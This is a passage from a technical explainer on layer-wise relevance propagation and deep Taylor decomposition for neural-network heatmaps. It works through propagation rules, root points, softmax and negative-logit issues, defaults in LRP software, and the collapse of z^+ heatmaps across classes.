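Positive shares have a numerical advantage, because if all shares are zero or more, none can be larger than the total they add up to. Bach and colleagues note that their simplest rule, which divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to the signed contributions of its inputs, can give arbitrarily large results when these contributions nearly cancel. For example, if two inputs contribute 10 and −9.9, the total is 0.1 and the shares are 100 and −99 times the relevance being divided.

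Consistency does not determine the heatmap, however. Spreading $f(x)$ evenly over all pixels is consistent, and so is assigning all of it to the first pixel. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore needs a way to set each pixel's share. Bach and colleagues had left open whether their proportional rules have an analytical justification, and the deep Taylor paper tries to provide one.

### Taylor expansion at a root point

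A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by a straight-line function with the same value and slopes at that point. Around a point $\tilde{x}$, it gives

$$f(x) = f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\bigg|_{\tilde{x}} (x_p - \tilde{x}_p) + \varepsilon$$

Each term in the sum multiplies the function's slope for one pixel by the difference between that pixel's value in the image and in the reference point. Deep Taylor decomposition uses these terms as the relevances. It leaves out the remainder $\varepsilon$, which contains the higher-order terms, most of which involve several pixels at once and are hard to divide among them. If $\tilde{x}$ is a root point and $\varepsilon$ is zero, the relevances add up exactly to $f(x)$.

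If $\tilde{x}$ is not a root point, the expansion does not assign the value $f(\tilde{x})$ to any pixel. Sensitivity analysis is an extreme case because, as Montavon and colleagues show, its squared slopes come from the same expansion around a point very close to $x$. Almost all of the function's value then remains in $f(\tilde{x})$, so a sensitivity map explains very little of that value.

A good root point removes the object while changing the image as little as possible. Searching for the nearest root of the whole network is slow and may fail. In the 2017 journal version, Montavon and colleagues add that in large networks the nearest root is often an image that looks identical to the original. The difference $x - \tilde{x}$ is then a pattern of invisible changes, which is useless as an explanation.

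Positivity also causes a difficulty. A smooth function that never goes below zero has zero slope in every direction wherever it touches zero inside its domain, so the expansion there assigns nothing to any pixel. ReLU networks avoid this because the ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) places the reference point just on the active side of the kink, where the neuron's value is positive but infinitesimal.

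The deep Taylor method expands each neuron separately instead of expanding the whole network at once. A neuron is a simple function of its inputs, so one can write down a root point directly instead of searching for it.

### One layer of ReLUs

The derivation starts with a network that has a single hidden layer. Its hidden neurons are ReLUs, and its output is their sum:

$$x_j = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Bigr), \qquad f(x) = \sum_j x_j$$

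Here $x_i$ are the inputs, $w_{ij}$ are the weights and $b_j$ are the biases. A sum of ReLUs is never negative. Montavon and colleagues also require every bias to be zero or negative. Every hidden neuron then outputs zero for a blank input, with all $x_i = 0$, so the function has at least one root.

The first step divides the output among the hidden neurons. At a root, $\sum_j \tilde{x}_j = 0$, and a ReLU can't produce a negative value, so every $\tilde{x}_j$ must be zero. The output's slope with respect to each hidden neuron is 1, so each neuron's relevance equals its activation, $R_j = x_j$.

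The second step divides each $R_j$ among the inputs. For an active neuron, one starts from the actual input and moves in some direction $v$ until the neuron's value reaches zero. Inserting that root point into the expansion gives

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

where $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the part of neuron $j$'s relevance that goes to input $i$. The fractions add up to one, so no relevance is lost. An input's total relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the hidden neurons. The propagation rules differ only in the direction $v$:

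- The **$w^2$ rule** moves along the weights ($v_i = w_{ij}$), which leads to the nearest root when inputs can be any real numbers. Each input's share is proportional to its squared weight.
- The **$z$ rule** moves straight towards the blank input ($v_i = x_i$). Each share is proportional to the signed contribution $x_i w_{ij}$, as in Bach and colleagues' simplest rule.
- The **$z^+$ rule** applies to inputs that are zero or more, such as the outputs of an earlier ReLU layer. It lowers only the inputs with positive weights, so each share is proportional to $x_i w_{ij}^+$, where $w_{ij}^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise.

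For example, a neuron with inputs (2, 1, 1), weights (1, 2, −1) and a bias of −1 receives contributions of 2, 2 and −1 from its inputs. Its value is therefore 2 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 2, and this is the relevance to divide.

| Rule | Root point | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | (5/3, 1/3, 4/3) | 1/3 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| $z$ | (2/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 4/3 | 4/3 | −2/3 | 2 |
| $z^+$ | (1, 1/2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

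All three are valid, conservative Taylor expansions of the same neuron at a root point. But the $z$ rule gives the third input a negative relevance, so positivity depends on the choice of root point.

The $w^2$ rule gives the third input positive relevance even though this input lowers the neuron's value. This happens because the root point raises the input from 1 to 4/3, which would help to switch the neuron off. The $w^2$ shares also don't depend on the input values, so a black pixel coded as zero can receive relevance. The $z^+$ rule avoids this because an input of zero always has a share of zero.

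Bach and colleagues' version of the $z$ rule instead includes the bias in the denominator, so the three inputs would receive 2, 2 and −1. These add up to 3, and the bias accounts for the remaining −1.

Pixels usually have a minimum and a maximum value, and the paper derives a fourth rule for them, the **$z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule**. If pixel $i$ can range from $l_i \le 0$ to $h_i \ge 0$, the root search moves pixels with positive weights towards $l_i$ and pixels with negative weights towards $h_i$. Each share is proportional to

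$$x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^- = (x_i - l_i)\,w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h_i)\,w_{ij}^-$$

where $w_{ij}^-$ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. Neither term on the right can be negative. In the second, both factors are zero or less.

Requiring biases to be zero or less also guarantees that the $z^+$ rule has a root point. In the example, setting the first two inputs to zero gives −1 − 1 = −2, so the neuron switches off before they reach zero. With a bias of +2, the result is −1 + 2 = 1, and the neuron is still active. One could still use the formula, but it would correspond to a root at (−0.5, −0.25, 1), and a layer of ReLUs can't produce negative values. A positive bias can even activate a neuron that has no positive contributions, and the $z^+$ rule would then divide by zero. With biases of zero or less, such a neuron is always off and has no relevance to pass on.

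### How the rules extend to deeper networks

In the one-layer network, a hidden neuron's relevance equals its activation. In a deeper network, it also depends on what the later layers do with that activation. A neuron that responds strongly to fur may matter for "cat" but not for "scooter". Expanding a neuron's relevance first requires a formula for that relevance in terms of the layer below, which Montavon and colleagues call a **relevance model**.

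Their training-free model assumes that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive constant, $R_j = x_j c_j$. Since $c_j$ is positive, it can go inside the ReLU:

$$R_j = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_i x_i\,(w_{ij} c_j) + b_j c_j\Bigr)$$

This has the same form as an ordinary neuron. Multiplying by a positive number does not change the sign of any weight or bias, so the earlier derivation still applies, and $c_j$ cancels from the $z^+$ shares. The relevance of a neuron in the layer below is then

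$$R_i = x_i c_i, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\, R_j$$

The resulting relevance is again an activation times a factor that is zero or more, so the same step works for each layer down to the input. The $z^+$ rule applies at every layer except the first, where the $w^2$ or $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule can replace it. Pooling layers, which combine groups of neurons, divide their relevance among the neurons in each group in proportion to their activations.

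The weak point is the assumption that $c_i$ is constant, because the formula for $c_i$ contains $x_i$. The justification in these papers is that $x_i$ appears only inside two nested sums, so changing $x_i$ should have little effect on $c_i$. That is plausible for a neuron with hundreds of inputs, but not for one with only a few. In the example above, halving the first input from 2 to 1 lowers its factor from 1/2 to 1/3.

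Conservation does not depend on this approximation, because the shares add up to one however $c_i$ varies. But the claim that the rule is a Taylor expansion of the relevance does depend on it. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) criticized this claim, partly because many of the root points lie where the network's slopes differ from those at the input.

The tutorial gives a small network that is useful for seeing the rules at work. It computes the larger of two non-negative inputs from three hidden ReLUs:

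$$\max(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac12 \max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac12 \max(0, x_2 - x_1) + \tfrac12 \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$$

For inputs (2, 1), the output is 2, and the hidden neurons have relevances of 0.5, 0 and 1.5. The $z^+$ rule sends all of the 0.5 to $x_1$ and divides the 1.5 in the ratio 2 to 1, so the inputs receive 1.5 and 0.5. Multiplying each input by its slope would give 2 and 0 instead. The tutorial uses this network to show that deep Taylor relevances change continuously. Near the line where the inputs are equal, (2, 1.9) gives 1.05 and 0.95, and (1.9, 2) gives 0.95 and 1.05. Multiplying by slopes would move all the relevance from one input to the other. The drawback of the smoothness is that $x_2$ receives a quarter of the relevance at (2, 1), even though setting it to zero would leave the output at 2.

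Deep Taylor decomposition is still a common way to justify propagation rules. For example, *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) introduces LRP through it. But it is no longer the only derivation. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) derive the $z^+$ rule without root points. They look for a way to send relevance backwards without loss while matching, as closely as possible, the proportions in which signals flowed forwards. They measure closeness by relative entropy, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

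Relative entropy, which this derivation uses, also normally compares non-negative shares, so Gibaru and Nyiri had to extend its definition to signed contributions to recover the $z$ rule. When they tested the rules on ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image network whose hidden values can be negative, the $z^+$ rule lost part of the output.

### Pairs of digits

Montavon and colleagues first tested their method on a network designed to meet its assumptions. Each image contained two handwritten MNIST digits side by side, and the task was to detect whether one was a 0, 1, 2 or 3. The other digit was a distractor between 4 and 9. The network had 28 × 56 input pixels, 400 hidden ReLUs and one output, the sum of the hidden neurons. The researchers kept all biases at zero or below throughout training.

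The network had no softmax. The researchers trained its single output with squared error to be 100 when a target digit was present and 0 otherwise. They chose this set-up so that all positive examples would have about the same total relevance and negative examples as little as possible. It also made an output of zero mean that no target digit was present, as the theory requires. A softmax classifier has no comparable target for its logits, because its training loss depends only on the differences between them.

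They compared four methods on this network, then added a second hidden layer and tested two relevance models, the training-free one and a "min-max" model. The min-max model is a small extra network trained to predict a neuron's relevance from the layer below. Its biases depend on the relevances above and are never positive.

| Network | Method | Conservative? | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Sensitivity analysis | no | yes |
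| One hidden layer | Taylor expansion at the nearest root | no | mostly |
| One hidden layer | Deep Taylor, $w^2$ rule | yes | yes |
| One hidden layer | Deep Taylor, $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule | yes | yes |
| Two hidden layers | Deep Taylor, min-max model | nearly | yes |
| Two hidden layers | Deep Taylor, training-free model | yes | yes |

The nearest-root method lost a large part of the relevance. Its reference points were not exact roots, because it used the nearest point where the output had fallen below a tenth of its original value. The min-max model was only nearly conservative because its relevance predictions contained some error.

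The paper had already proved that the deep Taylor rules would give these results on the one-layer network, so the results are better evidence that the implementation worked than that the explanations were right. Spreading relevance evenly over all pixels would also have passed both tests.

The heatmaps are better evidence. In the one-layer network, all the methods assigned most of the relevance to the target digit, but sensitivity analysis also marked the empty border of the image. The $w^2$ and $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ heatmaps were both blurred, but the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ heatmaps were complete and well aligned with the digits, while the $w^2$ heatmaps were slightly misaligned. With two hidden layers, the heatmaps from sensitivity analysis and the ordinary Taylor expansion became noisy and incomplete. The two deep Taylor models gave heatmaps of similar quality, which favors the training-free one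 because it needs no extra network. These are judgements by eye on a problem where the right location is obvious.

### From digits to ImageNet

The researchers then applied the training-free method to two ImageNet classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, without retraining them. They used the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule for the first layer and the $z^+$ rule for all higher layers.

These networks did not meet the method's assumptions, so the researchers made two adjustments. Some of the biases were positive, and the researchers treated each of these as an extra neuron that could receive relevance. In the small example above, a bias of +2 would raise the neuron's value to 5. The first two inputs and the bias would each receive 5/3, so a third of the relevance would not reach the inputs. The relevance still adds up to the output if the biases are counted, but the pixels' share alone no longer does.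 The networks also contained normalization layers, which rescale activations, and the researchers passed relevance through these as if they were not there.

Neither adjustment gives the class scores a meaningful zero. The researchers trained the digit network to output a value near zero when there was no target digit, but a shark logit near zero in an ImageNet classifier doesn't mean that the photograph contains no shark. In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues recommend preparing a network for the method during training by forcing biases to be zero or negative and preferring sum or average pooling to max pooling. This makes the root points easier to justify, but the network must still be trained to output zero when the class is absent.

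The heatmaps still looked sensible. They marked the dorsal fin of a shark, the head of a cat, the flame above some matchsticks and both frogs in a picture of two. They mostly ignored distracting patterns, such as the grass behind a motorcycle. When sheep overlapped in front of a background of the same color, or a scooter stood in a busy street, the heatmaps put much of the relevance on the background. The paper attributes this to the network having trouble with these images, as well as to the explanation method. The heatmaps for GoogLeNet, the more accurate network, put more relevance on the important parts.

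In the supplement, Montavon and colleagues compared the deep Taylor heatmaps with ones from LRP's signed rules. Deep Taylor had no settings to tune, and its heatmaps looked similar across networks and datasets. LRP also produced good heatmaps, but its best settings varied. One setting that gives weight to negative contributions worked well on CaffeNet, but it made the heatmaps too sparse on GoogLeNet and produced a lot of negative relevance on the digits. The LRP heatmaps were sharper, though, and tended to show very little relevance in irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues acknowledged these advantages and left explaining them to future work.

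## What happens when the function is negative or never reaches zero?

A softmax classifier has no output that meets the deep Taylor assumptions. Its class probabilities are positive but never zero, and its logits can be negative. The formulas still produce a heatmap in both cases, but the relevances may add up to only part of the output, or have the wrong sign.

### A class probability has no root point

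A class probability can't reach zero while the logits are finite, so a Taylor expansion has to start from a reference point $\tilde{x}$ where the probability $f(\tilde{x})$ is still positive. The expansion doesn't attribute $f(\tilde{x})$ to any feature.

The toy classifier shows how much this can leave out. With all three features equal to 1, class A has a probability of 0.665. A blank input gives logits of (0, 0, 0), so each class has a probability of 1/3. The slope of the probability with respect to feature $x_i$ is

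$$\frac{\partial p_A}{\partial x_i} = p_A\Bigl(\frac{\partial z_A}{\partial x_i} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\Bigr)$$

At the blank input, the three slopes are 2/9, 0 and 1/9. Each feature differs from the blank input by 1, so these are also the relevances. They add up to 1/3, and the function's value at the blank input adds another 1/3. The total of 2/3 is very close to the actual probability of 0.665, but half of it is not assigned to any feature.

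A reference point with a lower probability leaves more in the remainder. Changing $x_1$ to −10 lowers the probability of A to about 0.00003. But the slope of a class probability with respect to its own logit is $p_A(1-p_A)$, so it also drops to about 0.00003. Multiplying this slope by the difference of 11 in $x_1$ gives a relevance of about 0.0004, so nearly all of the 0.665 ends up in the remainder.

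Bach and colleagues suggest subtracting 0.5 from a probability, and with two classes this works well. Their simplest rule, called the basic rule from here on, is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

where $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to neuron $j$, and $z_j$ is the sum of these contributions and the bias. They justify it for activation functions that increase steadily and are zero at zero, such as the ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent. With two classes, the probability is a function of the log-odds $z$ alone, and

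$$p - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12 \tanh\bigl(\tfrac{z}{2}\bigr)$$

Subtracting 0.5 turns the probability into a rescaled hyperbolic tangent. Without the subtraction, the basic rule produces very large relevances near $z = 0$, and their signs flip when $z$ changes sign. Suppose two features contribute +1 and −0.99 to the log-odds, which gives $z = 0.01$ and a probability of 0.5025. The basic rule splits that probability into relevances of about +50 and −50. If the contributions change to +0.99 and −1, the probability falls only to 0.4975, but the relevances become about −49 and +50, so the heatmap reverses. With 0.5 subtracted first, the relevances stay close to +0.25 and −0.25 in both cases.

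With three or more classes, subtracting 0.5 from a class's probability puts the root in the wrong place. A class can win with a probability below 0.5, and it would then count as absent. When the classifier is maximally uncertain among $K$ classes, each has a probability of $1/K$, so with a thousand classes the shifted function is −0.499 where it should be zero. The log-odds have the same problem because they are also zero at a probability of 0.5.

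Subtracting $1/K$ instead makes the blank input of the toy classifier a root. The relevances of 2/9, 0 and 1/9 then add up to almost exactly the shifted value, 0.332. But a class can exceed $1/K$ without being predicted, as the first class does when the probabilities are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). A class is always predicted above 1/2 and never below $1/K$, but between those values the prediction depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes, so no constant can mark the decision boundary. Either subtraction also makes the function negative for some inputs, which deep Taylor decomposition does not allow.

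### Why a smooth function that touches zero doesn't help

One might try to solve this by training a smooth, non-negative output that really does reach zero. The expansion would then fail because, as mentioned earlier, such a function is flat wherever it touches zero. To see why, suppose that $f$ is never negative and that $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$ at some point inside its domain. Move a small distance $s$ from $\tilde{x}$ in any direction $v$. The average slope over this step is

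$$\frac{f(\tilde{x} + s v) - f(\tilde{x})}{s} = \frac{f(\tilde{x} + s v)}{s}$$

If $f$ is never negative, it has a minimum at any root $\tilde{x}$, so if it is differentiable there, its slope is zero in every direction. Each relevance is a slope at $\tilde{x}$ times the difference between an input value and its value at $\tilde{x}$, so every relevance is zero too. For example, $f(x) = x^2$ equals 9 at $x = 3$, but its only root is at 0, where its slope is zero, so the whole 9 goes into the remainder.

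This argument doesn't apply to the ReLU because the ReLU has a kink. For the earlier example of a neuron with weights (1, 2, −1), the slopes at a root point are (1, 2, −1) on the active side and (0, 0, 0) on the inactive side. As Sixt and Landgraf point out, deep Taylor decomposition uses the slopes from the active side. The slopes from the inactive side would assign no relevance.

Sixt and Landgraf also object to Montavon and colleagues' reason for keeping biases at zero or below, which is that this guarantees a blank input is a root. With a bias of −1, the neuron's value is zero for a blank input, but the neuron is already switched off there, so its slope is zero and an expansion at that point explains nothing. This seems a minor problem for a single neuron, because the straight line from the input to the blank input must cross the kink, and the $z$ rule uses that crossing.

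In deeper networks, it is harder to know how a root point affects the final output. Sixt and Landgraf computed root points for 1,000 random inputs to a small, untrained three-layer network with no positive biases. With the gamma rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions, 13.85% of the root points gave exactly the same output as the original input. One would expect a point chosen to remove the evidence to change the output at least a little.

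Montavon and colleagues mention a smooth replacement for the ReLU, which approaches it as the constant $k$ grows:

$$h(u) = \frac{1}{k}\log\bigl(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 e^{ku}\bigr)$$

The function $h$ is zero at $u = 0$ and has a slope of 1/2 there. It is slightly negative when $u$ is negative, falling towards $-(\log 2)/k$, so it is not a counterexample to the argument above. The more common smooth version, the softplus $\frac{1}{k}\log(1 + e^{ku})$, stays positive but never reaches zero, like a class probability. Even with $h$, an expansion at $u = 0$ recovers only about half of a neuron's value, because the slope there is half of what it is at large positive $u$. Sixt and Landgraf add that with smooth activation functions, each further layer of the decomposition introduces higher-order derivatives.

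In Montavon and colleagues' experiment with pairs of digits, the nearest-root method avoided flat roots by stopping where the output had fallen below a tenth of its original value. Some neurons are still active at such a point, so the slopes are not all zero, but about a tenth of the output stays unassigned. The total loss can be much larger. In their one-layer network, the output is a sum of ReLUs, so its slope can only increase on the way from the reference point to the input, as more neurons switch on. Take

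$$f(x) = \max(0, x) + \max(0, x - 1)$$

The function equals 5 at $x = 3$. It falls to 0.5, a tenth of that value, at $x = 0.5$, where only the first neuron is active and the slope is 1. The expansion assigns 1 × (3 − 0.5) = 2.5, which is half of the output.

Another solution applies to ReLU networks without biases. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, uses a scaled-down copy of the input, $\delta x$, as the reference point. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive $\delta$ multiplies its output by $\delta$ and leaves its slopes unchanged. The relevances then add up to $(1-\delta) f(x)$, which approaches the full output as $\delta$ approaches zero. This also works for negative outputs because the argument doesn't depend on the sign of $f$. The drawback, according to the paper, is that the reference point is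 usually very far from the input, which causes spurious negative relevance.

### Negative logits

Suppose two features feed directly into a logit without a bias and contribute +1 and −3, so the logit is −2. The basic rule gives the supporting feature (1 / −2) × (−2) = +1 and the opposing feature (−3 / −2) × (−2) = −3, which equal their contributions. The $z^+$ rule divides the −2 among the positive contributions only, so the supporting feature receives −2 and the opposing feature, which made the logit negative, receives nothing.

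The two relevances still add up to the logit, so checking conservation would not reveal the mistake. The derivation of the $z^+$ rule covers only neurons that end in a ReLU, whose outputs are never negative. Applying the rule in every layer anyway gives each pixel a relevance that is zero or has the same sign as the logit. Bach and colleagues rejected another rule because it had this property.

Logits are often negative for classes that the network did not choose. In one of Bach and colleagues' digit networks, the score for "6" was negative on an image of a 2, and the basic rule explained it sensibly. The lower part of the 2 had strongly positive relevance, because a 6 has strokes there too, but the arc at the top had even stronger negative relevance.

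The $z^+$ rule has a further problem because the sign of a logit depends on the common shift that the softmax discards. Adding 5 to the bias of every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the logit in the example becomes 1 − 3 + 5 = 3. Montavon and colleagues treat a positive bias as an extra neuron, so the $z^+$ rule divides the 3 in the ratio 1 to 5. The supporting feature now receives +0.5 and the bias receives 2.5.

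| Added to every logit | Logit | Basic rule: supporting | Basic rule: opposing | $z^+$ rule: supporting | $z^+$ rule: opposing | $z^+$ rule: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 1 | −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | −3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 48 | 1 | −3 | 0.94 | 0 | 47.06 |

For a shift of $t \ge 0$, the $z^+$ relevance of the supporting feature is $(t-2)/(t+1)$. It is negative below $t = 2$, zero at $t = 2$, and approaches 1 as $t$ grows, although all of these networks make identical predictions. The basic rule gives the features the same relevances in every row because it assigns the whole shift to the bias. It can't do this when the shift comes from a feature, like $x_2$ in the toy classifier, because the shift is then part of that feature's contribution.

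### Relevance lost to biases

The basic rule pays for this stability with a gap in conservation. The relevances that a neuron passes to its inputs add up to

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j\Bigl(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\Bigr)$$

With a shift of 5, the relevances of the two features add up to 3 × (1 − 5/3) = −2, although the logit is 3. The bias absorbs the remaining 5. For this reason, Samek and colleagues write conservation as an approximate equality and describe biases as potentially unexplainable.

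Bach and colleagues also mention redistributing the bias's relevance among the inputs. Sharing the 5 equally would give the features +3.5 and −0.5 instead of +1 and −3. Conservation would then hold exactly, but the heatmap would depend on an arbitrary constant. For explaining a prediction, I expect leaving the gap would do less harm.

The missing amount is at least visible as a difference between the logit and the sum of the heatmap.

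### Small denominators and two repairs

At the output, the relevance being divided is the logit itself, so it cancels the denominator of the basic rule. In lower layers, a neuron's relevance can be much larger than its total input $z_j$, which produces the enormous shares described earlier. Bach and colleagues propose two fixes.

The **epsilon rule** adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$, to keep it away from zero:

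$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The **alpha-beta rule** divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \Bigl(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} + \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\Bigr) R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

Here $z_j^+$ is the sum of the positive contributions and $z_j^-$ is the sum of the negative ones, with the bias included in the sum that matches its sign. The $z^+$ rule is the case $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$. The table shows how each rule divides a relevance of 1 in the earlier example, which has contributions of 10 and −9.9 and no bias.

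| Rule | Share of +10 | Share of −9.9 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100 | −99 | 1 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 9.09 | −9 | 0.09 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The epsilon rule does not conserve relevance, and in this example 91% of it disappears. A neuron with a total input of 10 would lose only 9%, so the loss occurs mainly at neurons whose positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. Bach and colleagues left $\varepsilon$ out of their experiments with larger digit networks because relevance was lost between layers, especially when they explained the score for a class other than the digit shown. This is probably because evidence for and against a wrong class cancels more often.

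The alpha-beta rule avoids this leak, though biases still absorb relevance. The rule does not preserve the balance between evidence for and against, because the user sets the ratio in advance. Contributions of 1,000 and −1 would also receive relevances of 2 and −1. With $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$, even the opposing input receives positive relevance. If a neuron has no negative contributions, the second fraction is 0/0, and treating it as zero with $\alpha = 2$ would double the relevance.

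The two repairs also behave differently when the logit is negative. For the logit of −2 with contributions of +1 and −3, the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ gives about +0.67 and −2, which are too small in magnitude but have the right signs. The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$ reverses the signs, giving −4 to the supporting feature and +2 to the opposing one.

Settings for the alpha-beta rule don't transfer directly between sources because the sign convention for $\beta$ varies. Julia-XAI's *API Reference*, which documents an LRP package for the Julia language, subtracts the $\beta$ term and requires $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Its default of $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ is $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ in Bach and colleagues' notation.

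### What LRP software does

Current software deals with the fact that the softmax never reaches zero by removing it. Julia-XAI's *Creating an LRP Analyzer* recommends explaining logits instead of probabilities and provides a function that strips the softmax from a network. If the user leaves it in, the package's model checks fail. The guide doesn't compare heatmaps made with and without the softmax, so it doesn't measure whether removing the softmax helps. The README example of iNNvestigate, an older explanation library, also strips the softmax before the analysis. SignXAI, which contains a version of iNNvestigate's code, includes a check that raises an error if it finds a softmax.

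There is a mathematical reason for these checks. Bach and colleagues' rules apply directly to a neuron whose value is some function of a sum, where each term in the sum depends on one input only. For such a neuron, the relative effect of two inputs can't depend on a third. With three classes, the effect of logit B on the probability of A, relative to the effect of logit A, is

$$\frac{\partial p_A / \partial z_B}{\partial p_A / \partial z_A} = -\frac{e^{z_B}}{e^{z_B} + e^{z_C}}$$

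This depends on logit C, so the softmax does not have the required form. Bach and colleagues suggest a Taylor approximation for layers that are too nonlinear for the rules.

Removing the softmax leaves the problem of negative logits, which software libraries handle inconsistently. Captum, a widely used PyTorch library, uses the model's output score as the initial relevance, according to its *LRP* documentation. The example in *Drop-in replacements*, the documentation for the transformer LRP library LXT, does the same. Julia-XAI sets the initial relevance to 1 by default, though users can switch this off.

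*Tutorial* (Montavon, 2016), a guide to implementing LRP, adds a ReLU after the last layer of a digit network, which turns every negative score into zero. The guide notes that this makes no difference for positive scores. But for each of the three digits whose scores it prints, five of the ten classes score 0.0, so a heatmap meant to explain why the network rejected one of those classes would be empty or nearly empty. The guide's second example, a network for photographs, keeps the original scores.

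These choices lead to very different explanations of the same logit of −2:

| Initial relevance | Rule in the last layer | Supporting feature (+1) | Opposing feature (−3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (Captum, LXT) | basic | 1 | −3 |
| −2 (Captum, LXT) | $z^+$ | −2 | 0 |
| 1 (Julia-XAI's default) | basic | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 (Julia-XAI's default) | $z^+$ | 1 | 0 |
| 0 (Montavon's digit network) | either | 0 | 0 |

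Setting the initial relevance to 1 corrects the sign under the $z^+$ rule but reverses both signs under the basic rule. The basic rule matters more because Julia-XAI uses it in every layer by default. Julia-XAI's preset rule combinations also use the epsilon rule with a tiny $\varepsilon$ in fully connected layers, which usually include the last layer.

Unless the user chooses a class, Julia-XAI explains the one with the highest output. That output is often positive, but the training loss doesn't guarantee this. Logits of (−2, −3, −4) give the same probabilities as the toy classifier's (2, 1, 0), but these settings would reverse the signs in the heatmap for the class with the highest output.

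## What does it cost to keep every relevance positive?

The $z^+$ rule produces clean heatmaps without negative values, but in a deep network its heatmaps for different classes can become almost identical. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) traces this to keeping relevance positive. A related but separate criticism of the Taylor argument behind the rules also applies to rules that allow negative relevance.

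### Multiplying non-negative matrices

Each layer's propagation rule can be written as a matrix, where row $i$ and column $j$ hold the share of neuron $j$'s relevance that goes to input $i$. Under the $z^+$ rule, no entry is negative and every column adds up to one. Passing relevance back through several layers multiplies their matrices. Take a network with two classes, A and B, and two neurons in every layer, with these matrices from the last layer to the first:

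$$Z_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Z_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Z_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.4 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the last layer, class A sends 90% of its relevance to the first neuron and class B sends 20%. Going back one layer and then another gives

$$Z_2 Z_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.66 & 0.38 \\ 0.34 & 0.62 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z_1 Z_2 Z_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.498 & 0.414 \\ 0.502 & 0.586 \end{pmatrix}$$

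The columns of the last matrix are the heatmaps for A and B. The gap between the classes in the top row shrank from 0.7 to 0.28 and then to 0.084, because each layer multiplies the gap by the difference between its two columns (0.4 for $Z_2$ and 0.3 for $Z_1$). When all entries lie between 0 and 1, this difference can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if the two neurons send all their relevance to different inputs. Negative entries remove this limit. For example, the columns (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5) each add to 1 but differ by 2, so a layer with these shares would double the gap.

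A matrix has rank one when all its columns are multiples of a single column. Sixt and colleagues prove that an endless product of non-negative matrices converges to rank one if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. They track the widest angle between the columns of the product. Each further matrix replaces the columns with non-negative mixtures of the old ones, which lie between the old columns, so the angle can't grow. Under these conditions it shrinks to zero. Once the product has rank one, the layers above can change only the size or the sign of the heatmap, and software removes differences in size when it rescales the heatmap for display.

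Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues simulated the convergence by multiplying random positive matrices, using layer sizes like those of VGG-16, an image network with 16 weight layers. After seven multiplications, the columns were identical up to rounding error. Convergence across the whole image is slower in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones, because each convolutional neuron receives input only from nearby locations.

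### Randomization tests

Sixt and colleagues then tested trained networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on 200 validation images. In one example, they used the $z^+$ rule to explain "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same picture. After they scaled both heatmaps to run from 0 to 1, the heatmaps differed by only 0.000371 in L1 norm, which measures absolute differences.

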